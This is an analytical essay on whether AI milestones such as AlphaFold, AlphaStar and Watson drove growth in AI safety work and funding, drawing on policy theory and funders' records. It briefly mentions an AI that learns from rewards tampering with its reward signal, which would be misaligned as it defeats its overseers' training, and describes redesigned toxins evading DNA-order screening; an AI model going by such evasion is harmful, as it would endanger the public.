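In 2018, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were working mainly on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to evaluate. OpenAI's researchers proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several AI assistants and a new system learns to imitate the result. DeepMind's researchers proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. In early 2019, a researcher reviewing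 the period named these three proposals as the main progress in AI safety. OpenAI published the debate proposal before it announced OpenAI Five, and all three were public before AlphaStar's first match.

All three deal with tasks where people struggle to tell good work from bad. In *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, the rules determine the winner, so a victory in either gave these researchers little reason to change their plans. A smaller finding was closer to their concerns. OpenAI had discovered serious bugs in a version of its program that beat good amateurs, including a large penalty for reaching level 25. Shah remarked that this was not encouraging for safety, because it meant a system could perform well despite mistakes its builders had not noticed.

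It is unclear whether either team grew after the games, because the list of safety organisations has no yearly staff figures. The largest known change came at the end of 2020, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and they founded Anthropic the following year. OpenAI had retired its *Dota 2* program twenty months before they left and had since released GPT-3, so the games are an unlikely cause.

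## A milestone in science: AlphaFold, 2018–2021

DeepMind built AlphaFold for a problem that biologists had worked on for half a century, and in 2020 it did so well that it made parts of their research obsolete. People who dismissed OpenAI Five and AlphaStar usually did so because the programs only played games, an objection that does not apply to AlphaFold. LessWrong readers discussed the result on the day it came out, and those who considered AI risk mostly thought it posed no new danger of that kind. A safety response came more than three years later, largely from biologists.

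### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which strongly influences what the protein can do. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but to find the shape they have to use laborious methods, such as growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. DeepMind put the cost at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per protein.

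In *DeepMind and CASP14*, the crystallographer Helliwell recounts two findings that made predicting a protein's shape look possible but hopelessly difficult. Christian Anfinsen, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972, showed that a small protein's amino acid sequence contains all the information it needs to fold. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could take an astronomical number of shapes. A protein folds far too quickly to be trying them at random, and a computer can't try them all either.

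The organisers of CASP, the contest that AlphaFold won, collect predictions before the true protein shapes are public. This prevents entrants from adjusting their programs to reproduce known answers, which is the easiest way to fool themselves in this kind of work.

The main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100. Scorers lay the predicted chain over the real one as closely as possible, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the size of an atom. If 60% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) ÷ 4 = 82.5. A stricter version halves the four distances. If only 35% of the same protein's amino acids are within half an ångström, its stricter score is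 (35 + 60 + 80 + 90) ÷ 4, or about 66. A program can therefore look close to a solution on the main score but far from one on the stricter version.

The protein researcher Mohammed AlQuraishi gave a rough guide to the ordinary score in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post from December 2020:

| Score | What the prediction gets right |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Nothing (random guesses score this much) |
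| About 50 | The rough overall shape |
| About 70 | The overall shape, accurately |
| Above 90 | The small details as well |
| Above 95 | Everything, as far as experiments can tell |

### Two contests, two years apart

The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a method that other groups had largely developed. It relied on evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often has to go with a change in the other, so the pair tends to vary together across species. The program worked in five steps:

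1. It collected the sequences of related proteins.
2. It looked for pairs of positions that had changed together.
3. A neural network estimated, for every pair of amino acids, how probable each possible distance between them was.
4. The program combined all these probabilities into a single measure of how badly any given shape fitted them.
5. It started from one shape and adjusted it little by little until the misfit was as small as it could make it.

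Jinbo Xu's group had independently thought of predicting distances but kept only the most probable one for each pair, while DeepMind's team used all the predicted distances. DeepMind's team had also planned more elaborate folding procedures, but found halfway through the contest that the simple adjustment in the last step was enough.

AlQuraishi had entered his own program that year, and it did badly. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, written just after the contest, he estimated that the field had advanced about 1.8 times as far as it usually did between contests. He credited about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple, good ideas and half to engineering, and said the problem was not solved. On the stricter score, the best programs were still far from a solution.

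He also wrote that the advance between the previous two contests had been about as large, but produced few if any headlines because academic groups had made it. DeepMind's publicity accounted for much of the difference in coverage, so the press attention AlphaFold got in 2018 reflected the company more than the size of the advance.

The 2020 result was a much bigger step. The old program had worked from a statistical summary of related sequences, but DeepMind rebuilt it to process the sequences directly and repeatedly adjust how much it relied on each. The team also trained all parts of the system together to predict the final shape. The median score was 92.4. AlphaFold gave the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets, up from about a third of targets in 2018. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70, and AlQuraishi suggested a mitigating explanation for each: two of the structures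 had been determined by a method often used on floppy molecules, and three of the proteins normally sit inside larger assemblies.

Some people suspected an easy year. The organisers had checked, and the targets were harder than in the previous few contests.

AlQuraishi's forecasts show how far the result was from what specialists expected. After the 2018 contest, he thought programs would get the overall shapes right by about 2022 and the fine details only in the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind would call the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80, which would already have been two years ahead of his schedule. He had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

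Others called it biology's "ImageNet moment", after the contest that AlexNet won. AlQuraishi thought the comparison too weak, because AlexNet had shown that a new method could beat the old ones, and a 2016 paper from Xu's group had already done that in his field. He wrote that AlphaFold was more like having the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012.

### What "solved" meant

The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi thought most attendees agreed. He knew the word "solved" would annoy people, so he explained what he meant. In his view, AlphaFold had turned most of protein structure prediction from a scientific problem, where nobody knows whether a route to the answer exists, into an engineering problem, where competent people know what has to be done, though doing it may take more effort than everything before. How a protein folds, step by step,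 was still a scientific problem, and might remain one for five years or a hundred.

Helliwell was more guarded. He accepted that the judges had seen a breakthrough, but thought the claim of laboratory accuracy needed checking case by case and atom by atom, because the exact positions of the atoms determine how a protein works. About a third of all proteins contain metals, and predicting which metal sits where was not solved. He also thought the achievement did not extend to proteins made of several separately folding parts, whereas AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold handled them well, though nobody had tested this thoroughly. AlphaFold's training data came from an open archive that laboratories had spent decades filling with protein structures, and Helliwell was uneasy that a private company now held the program.

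DeepMind addressed some of that concern in July 2021, when it published the method and code and worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to put predicted structures for nearly every human protein online for free. The same year, its parent company, Alphabet, founded a drug-discovery firm, Isomorphic Labs. As with AlexNet, the earliest funding went toward doing more with the new capability.

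### Twenty-two comments

On 30 November 2020, the day of the announcement, adamShimi (2020), in *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, gave an initial judgement on LessWrong that AlphaFold was a useful application of AI that did not really improve AI's capabilities, and was therefore simply good news, even to someone concerned with safety. adamShimi also asked readers for their views.

Most of the 22 comments were about biology. John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, predicted that the result would make little difference to biology or medicine. He argued that what matters about a protein is which reactions it takes part in and how fast, and that measuring these directly is cheaper than working them out from its shape. Others replied that a chemist who knows the shape can design a drug to fit it. Wentworth's prediction has held up poorly, at least for biology. Laboratories use AlphaFold routinely, and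 two of its makers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. One commenter expected the shares of gene-editing companies to rise.

Five comments dealt with risk. DirectedEvolution doubted that many technical advances are an unqualified good, arguing that better bioengineering might make bioweapons easier to create and that any success for AI creates more demand for AI. adamShimi answered "Fair enough" and explained that the post had been about existential risk from AI, which this result did not directly increase "in the way that GPT-3 does".

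James_Miller then argued that AlphaFold might be dangerous indirectly, by drawing a great deal of money and talent into AI and so bringing superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, sooner. adamShimi agreed, but pointed out that this was true of every advance in AI, and thought that if advances were going to come anyway, it was better for them to be like this one. The last of the five, dxu, also saw little direct danger, but took the result, like AlphaGo before it, as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

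This is a small sample, and the commenters were writing before DeepMind had published its method. Still, it is good evidence of which step between the milestone and safety work failed in this group. They heard the news at once and understood it. The two who saw a danger in faster AI progress saw the same danger in any other success, so their argument gives nobody a particular reason to act on AlphaFold.

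A week after the announcement, Jack Clark also called AlphaFold a profound result in issue 226 of his widely read newsletter, *Import AI*. He concluded that a system with enough computing power and a clever design might answer many of science's basic questions. Clark was then in charge of policy at OpenAI and soon afterwards helped to found Anthropic, so he was not indifferent to safety. The issue's section on AI policy covered a new database of AI accidents, the Los Angeles police's use of face recognition, and Google's dispute with its ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, but did not mention AlphaFold.

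### Nothing to supervise

There is a reasonable argument that AlphaFold didn't call for more AI safety work. It predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. It doesn't choose actions, and it has no goals that deception would serve. Laboratories can check its predictions, though this takes time and money, and CASP tested them against experimental results. Safety researchers at the time were focused on proposals, such as debate between AI systems, for supervising work that people can't easily check. On this argument, AlphaFold changed little for their research.

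AlphaFold's usefulness also made alarm less likely. People were thinking about new medicines, and even readers who worried about AI in general preferred this kind of progress to other kinds.

The opposing view is that AlphaFold showed how quickly one laboratory can overtake a field. AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that researchers on protein structure prediction numbered in the low hundreds, across dozens of academic groups, and that DeepMind had beaten them with a team of about ten. Two years later, although the whole field had been warned and was trying to catch up, DeepMind won by a much wider margin. Perhaps one laboratory could do the same in general AI, giving the world very little notice. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to start safety work early, even if AlphaFold itself is harmless.

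Whether the lesson applies to general AI depends on why the field was so easy to overtake. AlQuraishi blamed causes partly specific to the field. Groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each contest was over, so they learned from one another only once every two years. He thought Xu's group and a rival group together knew enough in 2018 to build something close to AlphaFold. University laboratories had almost no professional software engineers, and drug companies, which stood to gain the most, had spent next to nothing on the problem. General AI has none of these handicaps. Several rich companies work on it, watch each other closely and hire each other's staff.

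### The argument of September 2021

This question came up when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, joined by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, spent several days in September 2021 arguing online about how abruptly AI would become powerful. The answer matters for safety because weaker systems will give warning and let people practise on them if progress is gradual, whereas the first dangerous system may also be the first one anybody takes seriously if progress comes in leaps.

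Yudkowsky did use AlphaFold as evidence, listing the 2020 version with nuclear weapons, AlphaGo and the evolution of humans as examples of leaps. He stressed that it shocked protein researchers even though the 2018 version had already shocked them. In his view, its ingredients were already scattered across the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He said that the people who found arguments for gradual progress comforting were the ones AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold had caught unprepared.

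But he admitted that neither version of AlphaFold had affected the outside world much so far. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait years for permission to sell it.

Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold was good for or how large its research community was, and guessed that its value was fairly small. He did not count a sudden rise in a score against his view, since he expected such jumps wherever people had invested little. He would be surprised by a research project whose results were worth vastly more than it had cost, but a return of ten times the cost would not be enough if someone had picked the case because it went well.

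Yudkowsky and Christiano could therefore agree on nearly all the facts about AlphaFold and still draw opposite conclusions, because Yudkowsky looked at how far the frontier had moved in two years and Christiano looked at how much that progress was worth. They spent far more of the debate on AlphaGo and its successors, probably because both knew much more about Go.

Independent forecasts fall between the two positions. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events, forecasters had given a breakthrough in protein folding a better than 80% chance by 2031 ever since early 2019. They expected it to happen, then, but probably not so soon. (The site's criteria for a breakthrough were so strict that the 2020 result did not technically meet them.)

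None of this could have shown up as growth in safety work, because Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra were already working on AI risk when AlphaFold gave them new material for their arguments. The counts would have risen only if AlphaFold had persuaded someone doing other work to switch.

### Running the program backwards

In the most popular comment in the LessWrong thread, a user wondered whether the system could work in reverse, taking a shape and returning a sequence that folds into it. When adamShimi asked what that would be useful for, the commenter answered that it would help engineer new proteins, a field they described as rudimentary.

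It soon improved. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had been among the strongest in the contest for years, built a similar program after seeing DeepMind's 2020 results. By the end of 2022 the laboratory had produced tools that design new proteins, including one that does just what the commenter had imagined.

These tools make DirectedEvolution's worry about weapons more concrete. Someone who wants to make a dangerous protein usually has to order the DNA for it from a company, and many companies compare each order with a list of known toxins and disease-causing organisms. A design tool might produce a protein that works like a listed toxin but has a sequence different enough for the comparison to miss it. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that they tested this on a computer, without making the proteins. Some of the screening programs in use missed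 many redesigned toxins, and an update caught most of them.

By then, protein scientists had already acted. Baker's institute hosted a meeting on the subject in autumn 2023, and in March 2024 he and many colleagues published voluntary commitments. The signatories promised, among other things, to assess the risks of the tools they build and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. There is no penalty for breaking these commitments, but outsiders could check whether signatories keep at least some of them.

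Before releasing AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside specialists in biosecurity, research and industry, following a smaller round of consultation for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with DNA, drugs and other molecules, including some cases that the 2020 program did not cover. At first DeepMind offered it only through a website with limits on use, and many scientists complained because they wanted the code. Six months later, DeepMind released the code and gave academics access to the trained weights on request.

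Governments have also focused on DNA orders, because that is where a computer design has to become a physical thing. In May 2025 a US executive order directed officials to revise the federal rules on screening. The administration's AI plan that July proposed requiring every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. In December the European Commission proposed a law that would make such checks compulsory, leaving the European Parliament and national governments to take it up in 2026.

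### Did AlphaFold cause any of this?

The commitments came three years and three months after the 2020 contest. By then, ChatGPT had prompted governments to discuss the dangers of AI, and the meeting at Baker's institute took place in the same autumn as the first international summit on AI safety. The scientists could plausibly have made similar commitments a little later without AlphaFold. They seem unlikely to have made them in 2021, when tools for designing proteins were still weak.

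DNA screening predates AlphaFold. In 2009 the main suppliers formed a consortium to screen orders, and plans for an international body to spread the practice were under way before the 2020 contest. AI added a new reason for screening and some new technical problems.

DeepMind's consultations have the clearest link to the milestone, because the company was asking about the risks of its own program. The link to Baker's tools is less direct. His group had worked on protein design for decades, but DeepMind's success changed the group's methods, and without the new methods there would have been less to make promises about.

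### Who paid, and who counted it

Very little of this work needed a new budget. Most of the scientists who signed the commitments were already paid to design proteins and continued to do so. DeepMind's staff ran its consultations, civil servants wrote the rules, and suppliers bear most of the cost of screening. Philanthropy supported some related work, such as the development of free screening software, but Open Philanthropy ran its biosecurity grants and AI grants as separate programmes.

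For this reason, the series that stayed flat after AlphaFold could hardly have registered any of it. It would not appear in MIRI's accounts, and there is no reason for the list of safety organisations to include a protein laboratory or a DNA company. The count of conference papers misses biologists, who publish mainly in journals. Since Coefficient Giving now treats the design of bioweapons as an AI risk, a grant on this subject might today appear under either heading.

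Some of this work does count as AI safety work under the definition used here. DeepMind's consultations were paid work to prevent severe harm from an advanced AI system. The commitments qualify by their aim, though hardly anyone was paid to work on them. Ordinary DNA screening does not qualify, because it guards against dangerous orders regardless of how the customer got the sequence.

Including the part that qualifies would barely change the counts. If each of DeepMind's 50 specialists gave two days, the total would be 100 working days, less than half of one full-time job for a year, in a field with about 1,100 full-time jobs. A promise to change suppliers takes even less time but may do more for safety than several full-time jobs.

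Biologists did respond to AlphaFold, but they were asking a different question from the safety institutes. The institutes were asking whether people would lose control of a general AI, and most of those who looked at AlphaFold in 2020 reasonably found little relevant to that question, apart from a hint about the speed of AI progress. The biologists asked what somebody could do with the tools that came after AlphaFold. They began to act once those tools worked, and they already had laboratories, suppliers and a habit of setting their own rules.

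## Timing: the people, money and arguments already in place

The biologists who responded to AlphaFold's successors already had laboratories, salaries and suppliers. People who worried about general AI had almost no comparable resources when Watson won in 2011, and a good deal more when AlphaStar won in 2019. If timing explains why safety work did not visibly grow after either win, the explanation is probably different for each.

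### Events and the people ready for them

Political scientists have long asked why some disasters lead to new laws and others only to headlines. Between 1976 and 1979 John Kingdon held 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. In a 1984 book he described three processes, or streams, that run side by side and mostly separately:

- Problems: people come to see some condition as one that the government should deal with.
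- Proposals: specialists write, criticise and refine solutions, often years before anyone in power wants one.
- Politics: elections, the public mood and changes of office affect what those in power are willing to do.

Occasionally a disaster or an election opens a "window", a short period in which action is possible. Action follows only if someone, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, attaches a proposal to the problem and takes it to a person willing to act. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon built on the 1972 "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which people look for problems to fit their solutions as often as they look for solutions to their problems.

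Many opportunities for policy change arise, and most pass unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone has had time to think of a solution, so a solution may have to exist beforehand.

Kingdon's first two streams apply easily to a field funded mainly by philanthropy, if a proposal means a research plan or an organisation that a donor could pay for. The third, politics, has to be replaced by the priorities of a few donors. A convinced donor can act at once without a majority, but no voters punish a donor who ignores a problem, and nothing forces a decision. Windows open mostly when a grant runs out or a foundation reviews its priorities.

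Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. In the 1990s he compared several kinds of disaster and found that an event's size did not determine what followed. Seismologists and engineers formed an organised group that used each major earthquake to press Congress for research and safer building. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Congress had argued over an oil pollution law for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in March 1989, and it passed the law 17 months later.

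Birkland's theory needs a bigger change than Kingdon's to fit AI milestones, because a computer that wins a quiz hurts nobody. Unlike an earthquake, it reveals a possible harm only to people who already accept a long argument about where such machines are heading. How alarming a milestone looks therefore depends on how many people with money have heard and believe that argument when it happens.

### One agreed problem and no agreed work, 2011–2012

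Very few people had heard the argument about AI risk in 2011, but one of them was Holden Karnofsky, who later led the field's largest funder. That February, the month of Watson's broadcast, he interviewed the Singularity Institute. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival and that a friendly one would be immensely valuable, but he doubted that the Institute's work would help create it. GiveWell (2010) had already told readers that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

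In May Karnofsky put the objection to Jaan Tallinn on a call. According to GiveWell's record, he compared safety research at that stage to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Dario Amodei, also on the call, thought the notions of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is worse than trying something too early. He knew of two to five research groups worldwide that took safety seriously.

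In Kingdon's terms, these three largely agreed on the problem but disagreed about whether any proposal existed. The Institute's main theoretical question was how a program could keep rewriting its own code without losing its original goal. Few people who trained neural networks professionally would have seen this as a question about their systems.

Another obstacle was that GiveWell, the future funder, recommended only charities with proven results, which no organisation working on a future technology could show. In a paper for its August 2012 board meeting, weeks before AlexNet's win, GiveWell (2012) was still only considering whether to relax that condition. Karnofsky (2012) also published a long critique of the Institute, whose director, Luke Muehlhauser, generally accepted the complaints about the Institute's past competence as an organisation.

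### A donor in March 2011

Suppose Maria watches Watson win, reads about machine intelligence for a few weeks, and decides in March to give $100,000 to make it safe.

She would probably start with the Institute. Its four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000 a year. Her gift could cover a little under half their combined pay, but donors were already covering it. The visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, so she could have funded it for more than six months, but it was due to end that same month. A "Rationality Bootcamp" would replace it in June. The staff could name two other uses for the money: better living and working quarters, and Michael Vassar's panel on subjects such as nutrition.

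She could also simply have strengthened the Institute's finances. *SIAI*, the LessWrong review of the Institute's tax returns, found that the Institute's assets would not cover a year of spending and that it had reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. A reserve would have been useful, but it would not have paid for any new research that spring.

Muehlhauser later complained that the staff Karnofsky interviewed had represented the Institute badly, and pointed to the plans it had published since. That is a fair defence of the Institute, but the plans were not published until August, so in March Maria would have heard what Karnofsky heard.

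She could have offered to pay for a post at Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but the university would have needed months to advertise and fill it. No foundation was inviting machine-learning researchers to apply for safety grants, so she would have had to find a professor herself and explain what she wanted done. If she had wanted to work in the field rather than donate, she would have had a handful of possible employers worldwide.

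Maria could instead have waited, which would have given her a better choice of researchers but paid for less of their time. At an assumed return of 7% a year, her $100,000 would have grown to about $140,000 by March 2016. That year, Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 for each. Maria's savings would have paid for one of them for four to seven months. In 2011 the original $100,000 equalled 15 months of Yudkowsky's salary, though the 2016 figure presumably covers offices and support staff as well as pay.

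None of these choices would have been visible in the records. If Maria had given everything to the Institute at once, its contributions for 2011 would have been about $764,000, 1% more than the year before. Twenty donors like her would have been easy to see, but they would have found the same lack of plans, and several might have decided not to give for that reason.

Watson's case therefore fits the timing explanation well, but it does not rule out the others. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists recent progress that his technical advisers thought significant to AI researchers. The list includes the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition but, as he says explicitly, omits Watson. If the funder of 2016 had existed in 2011, with the same advisers, it would probably have ignored Watson anyway. AlexNet's timing mattered more, because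 the funder and its advisers recognised its importance once they had a budget.

### How the largest funder chose

Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, began to work on AI risk in 2015 and made it a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky published its reasons that May. Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important they were, how much others neglected them, and whether useful work was possible. Karnofsky had long thought AI risk was important and neglected, but his main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work on it.

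He had changed his mind for two reasons. He now put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years, so the methods of the time might still matter when it came. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that some technical problems were worth working on no matter when it came, such as how to prevent a program that learns from rewards from tampering with its reward signal. In June his advisers Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, with three colleagues, published a list of such problems in terms that machine-learning researchers used every day.

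Milestones contributed to the first change because the 10% estimate was based partly on successes since 2012. Only the second change gave the funder something to fund, and that change came from conversations.

The new programme also had more money than it could easily spend. Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants, ones that needed little investigation, and said senior staff time was scarcer than money. His team had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle and had held 25. The MIRI grant shows how much work one decision could take, and a milestone could do little to speed that up. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. Eight outside academics and four technical advisers reviewed papers, and the staff and advisers met for a day. The programme then granted MIRI $500,000.

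Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says there were few obvious ways to help in those years, so it funded academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists. It was still unsure about policy in 2020, when Muehlhauser, who by then worked there, wrote that he could not tell whether tighter regulation would reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. So even after the game victories, the largest funder had no law it was ready to push for if the public had demanded one.

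### Budgets already spoken for in 2019

| | March 2011 | Mid-2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main private money | Peter Thiel and a few others | Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk's gift of 2015 | Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, smaller funds |
| Work that a gift could pay for | Essays, conferences, theory of programs that rewrite themselves | The same theory, and a first list of problems in machine-learning terms | University centres, doctoral fellowships, several research agendas |
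| What was scarce | Plans for using more money | The funder's senior staff time | Grantmakers' time and money not yet promised |

By 2019 Maria could easily have found something to support, but most of the big donors' money was following decisions from earlier years. Open Philanthropy was in the third year of its three-year grants to OpenAI and MIRI, and it launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute in Washington, with $55 million over five years. Spread evenly, the three grants came to about $22 million for 2019 ($10 million for OpenAI, $1.25 million for MIRI and $11 million for CSET). A new centre with a five-year budget takes many months to plan, so AlphaStar's January broadcast cannot have prompted this one.

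Under such a schedule, a rich funder can always respond by adding a grant. But nobody has to reconsider the total until a grant comes up for renewal, and by then several other things have happened.

A few people also made most of the judgements. Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant, so he was well placed to follow the *Dota 2* project from inside, and Amodei was one of the company's senior researchers. A focusing event, in Birkland's sense, reaches the public and decision-makers at the same time, but the people whose opinions moved the most money may already have known what the 2018 and 2019 matches showed.

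Tallinn's giving shows that earlier pledges and asset prices can also move a donor's total. In 2017 he began to fund grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and in 2019 a new body, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, took over that work. It usually holds two rounds a year. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, his grants rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mostly because of a pledge he had made in 2020 and a steep rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The increase came in the year after AlphaFold's second win, so anyone who had only the dates and totals could easily have attributed it to AlphaFold.

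### When a funder already expects progress

Karnofsky called his 10% estimate fairly stable and thought that lowering it would take at least another 6 to 12 months of investigation. A funder with such a forecast has little reason to change its budget when a result it expected arrives.

Suppose that, before a milestone happens, the funder puts the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at p and the chance of the milestone happening by a certain date at m. Once the milestone has happened, the funder's estimate for transformative AI can rise to at most p ÷ m, because the chance of both happening cannot be greater than p. If p is 10%, the limit is 12.5% when m is 80% and 20% when m is 50%. The estimate could rise towards certainty only if the funder had thought the milestone very unlikely, with m at 10%.

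If the funder spends in proportion to its estimate, the expected milestone justifies a budget increase of at most a quarter. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary so much that a year has to reach about 2.7 times the average before it stands out. A reasonable increase would therefore not be visible in the totals, and the funder might not make it at all, because each new grant takes so long to investigate.

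Small revisions add up. Five milestones that each raise the estimate by the full quarter would take it from 10% to just over 30%, though none would be visible in the accounts on its own. Something like this may have happened. Coefficient Giving now says that some of its early views felt radical but look accurate or even conservative in hindsight. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, moved her middle estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

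The argument is also consistent with a growing budget. A funder that expects rapid progress should start spending before the progress comes, as this one did in 2016, and keep expanding as fast as its staff can find good grants. It may therefore have budgeted for progress like AlphaStar's before AlphaStar won.

But a funder that considered games irrelevant would have produced the same budget figures. Karnofsky published no estimate for *StarCraft II*, so nobody can work out how much the win should have changed his expectations. Private forecasts from 2017 or 2018, if any survive, would be better evidence than any budget.

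### Smoke under the door

A funder that has already made up its mind does not need a signal. Most people had not made up their minds, and in 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no milestone would ever give them a signal. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room.

| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
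|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
| Three real students | Someone in three of the eight groups |

If three students had each reacted as readily as a student alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is very large, and Yudkowsky says he has read a number of replications.

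He attributes this to embarrassment. Each student tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, and sees two people who look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

Yudkowsky thinks there will be signs that general AI is close but never a clear alarm, for three main reasons. First, even leading experts misjudge what is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and helped achieve it two years later. Second, every milestone may show either that machines have become cleverer or that the task was easier than people thought. He says people mostly learned the latter when Deep Blue won at chess. Third, the signs that prominent researchers say would convince them, such as knowing how to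 build general AI with their current tools, would appear only when it was nearly finished.

He therefore advises people to start working on safety now, because anyone who waits for a clear sign will still be waiting when it is too late.

The argument describes much of what happened after Watson and the games, when each result could be dismissed as a trick. But a student in the experiment who sees two calm people may also sincerely conclude that the smoke is harmless. In February 2011, Karnofsky told the Institute that the people who ought to know better mostly seemed to ignore its arguments or disagree with them. He was openly treating their lack of concern as evidence. To be persuaded, someone in his position would need respected researchers to change their minds, which would count for more than a victory in a game.

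Tallinn relied more on his own judgment than on other people's reactions. Before he became a donor, he spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, and didn't find one. In a field with few donors, one person who is willing to look odd can supply a large share of the money, so embarrassment matters less than it would in a mass movement.

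Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them, and suggested that people could agree in advance to treat some arbitrary result as the signal and practise responding to it. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that anyone organised enough to hold the drill could start work without it. Another reader had long thought that an AI winning at Go would be one of the signs that the end was near, and became far more worried when AlphaGo won, so the milestone did serve as an alarm for that reader. A third, who expected general AI to arrive later than Yudkowsky did, agreed that useful safety work probably existed but worked on applications of AI instead, mainly because that was the job she was able to do, which an alarm would not by itself have changed.

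### Whether ChatGPT was an alarm

Yudkowsky predicted that no event would make everybody agree that general AI was close. That has held up so far, since experts still give dates decades apart. He also suggested that people would not feel free to act without such agreement. But safety work grew after ChatGPT while the argument about dates went on as before. Governments set up safety institutes and many researchers spoke publicly about extinction, so people evidently needed much less than common knowledge to act.

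One of his supporting claims also looks weaker. He wrote that some researchers would believe in general AI only when a machine seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and that such a machine would already be general AI. A later reader of the essay remarked that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation, and asked whether general AI had arrived. Most people thought it had not. Conversational ability came early enough to be a useful sign, and some of those who had been waiting for it acted.

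Yudkowsky mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's public warnings as events that had already changed what people could say without embarrassment, and he allowed that there might be more. If acceptability grows in steps like these, later events need to do less than earlier ones.

The essay also cannot explain why ChatGPT drew a response and Watson did not, because it predicts much the same silence after every milestone. Kingdon's model can explain the difference, at least in part. Someone alarmed by a chatbot in early 2023 could apply to dozens of organisations, several funds and the safety teams of the largest AI companies. If the same chatbot had appeared in February 2011, alarmed users would have found that the Institute had no immediate plans for using more money.

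## Comparison with AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The contrast between Watson and ChatGPT is meaningful only if ChatGPT caused safety work to grow. People make similar claims about AlphaGo in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020. The records support the claim about ChatGPT best, though not on every measure. The claim about GPT-3 is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other events in 2021. The claim about AlphaGo is mostly wrong, at least for funding.

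### AlphaGo and the money already on its way

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched the Seoul match.

Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates what organisations spent in those years on reducing the risk from superintelligent machines.

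| Year | Estimated spending | Ratio to previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | |
| 2015 | $3.28m | 1.87 |
| 2016 | $6.56m | 2.00 |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | 1.60 |

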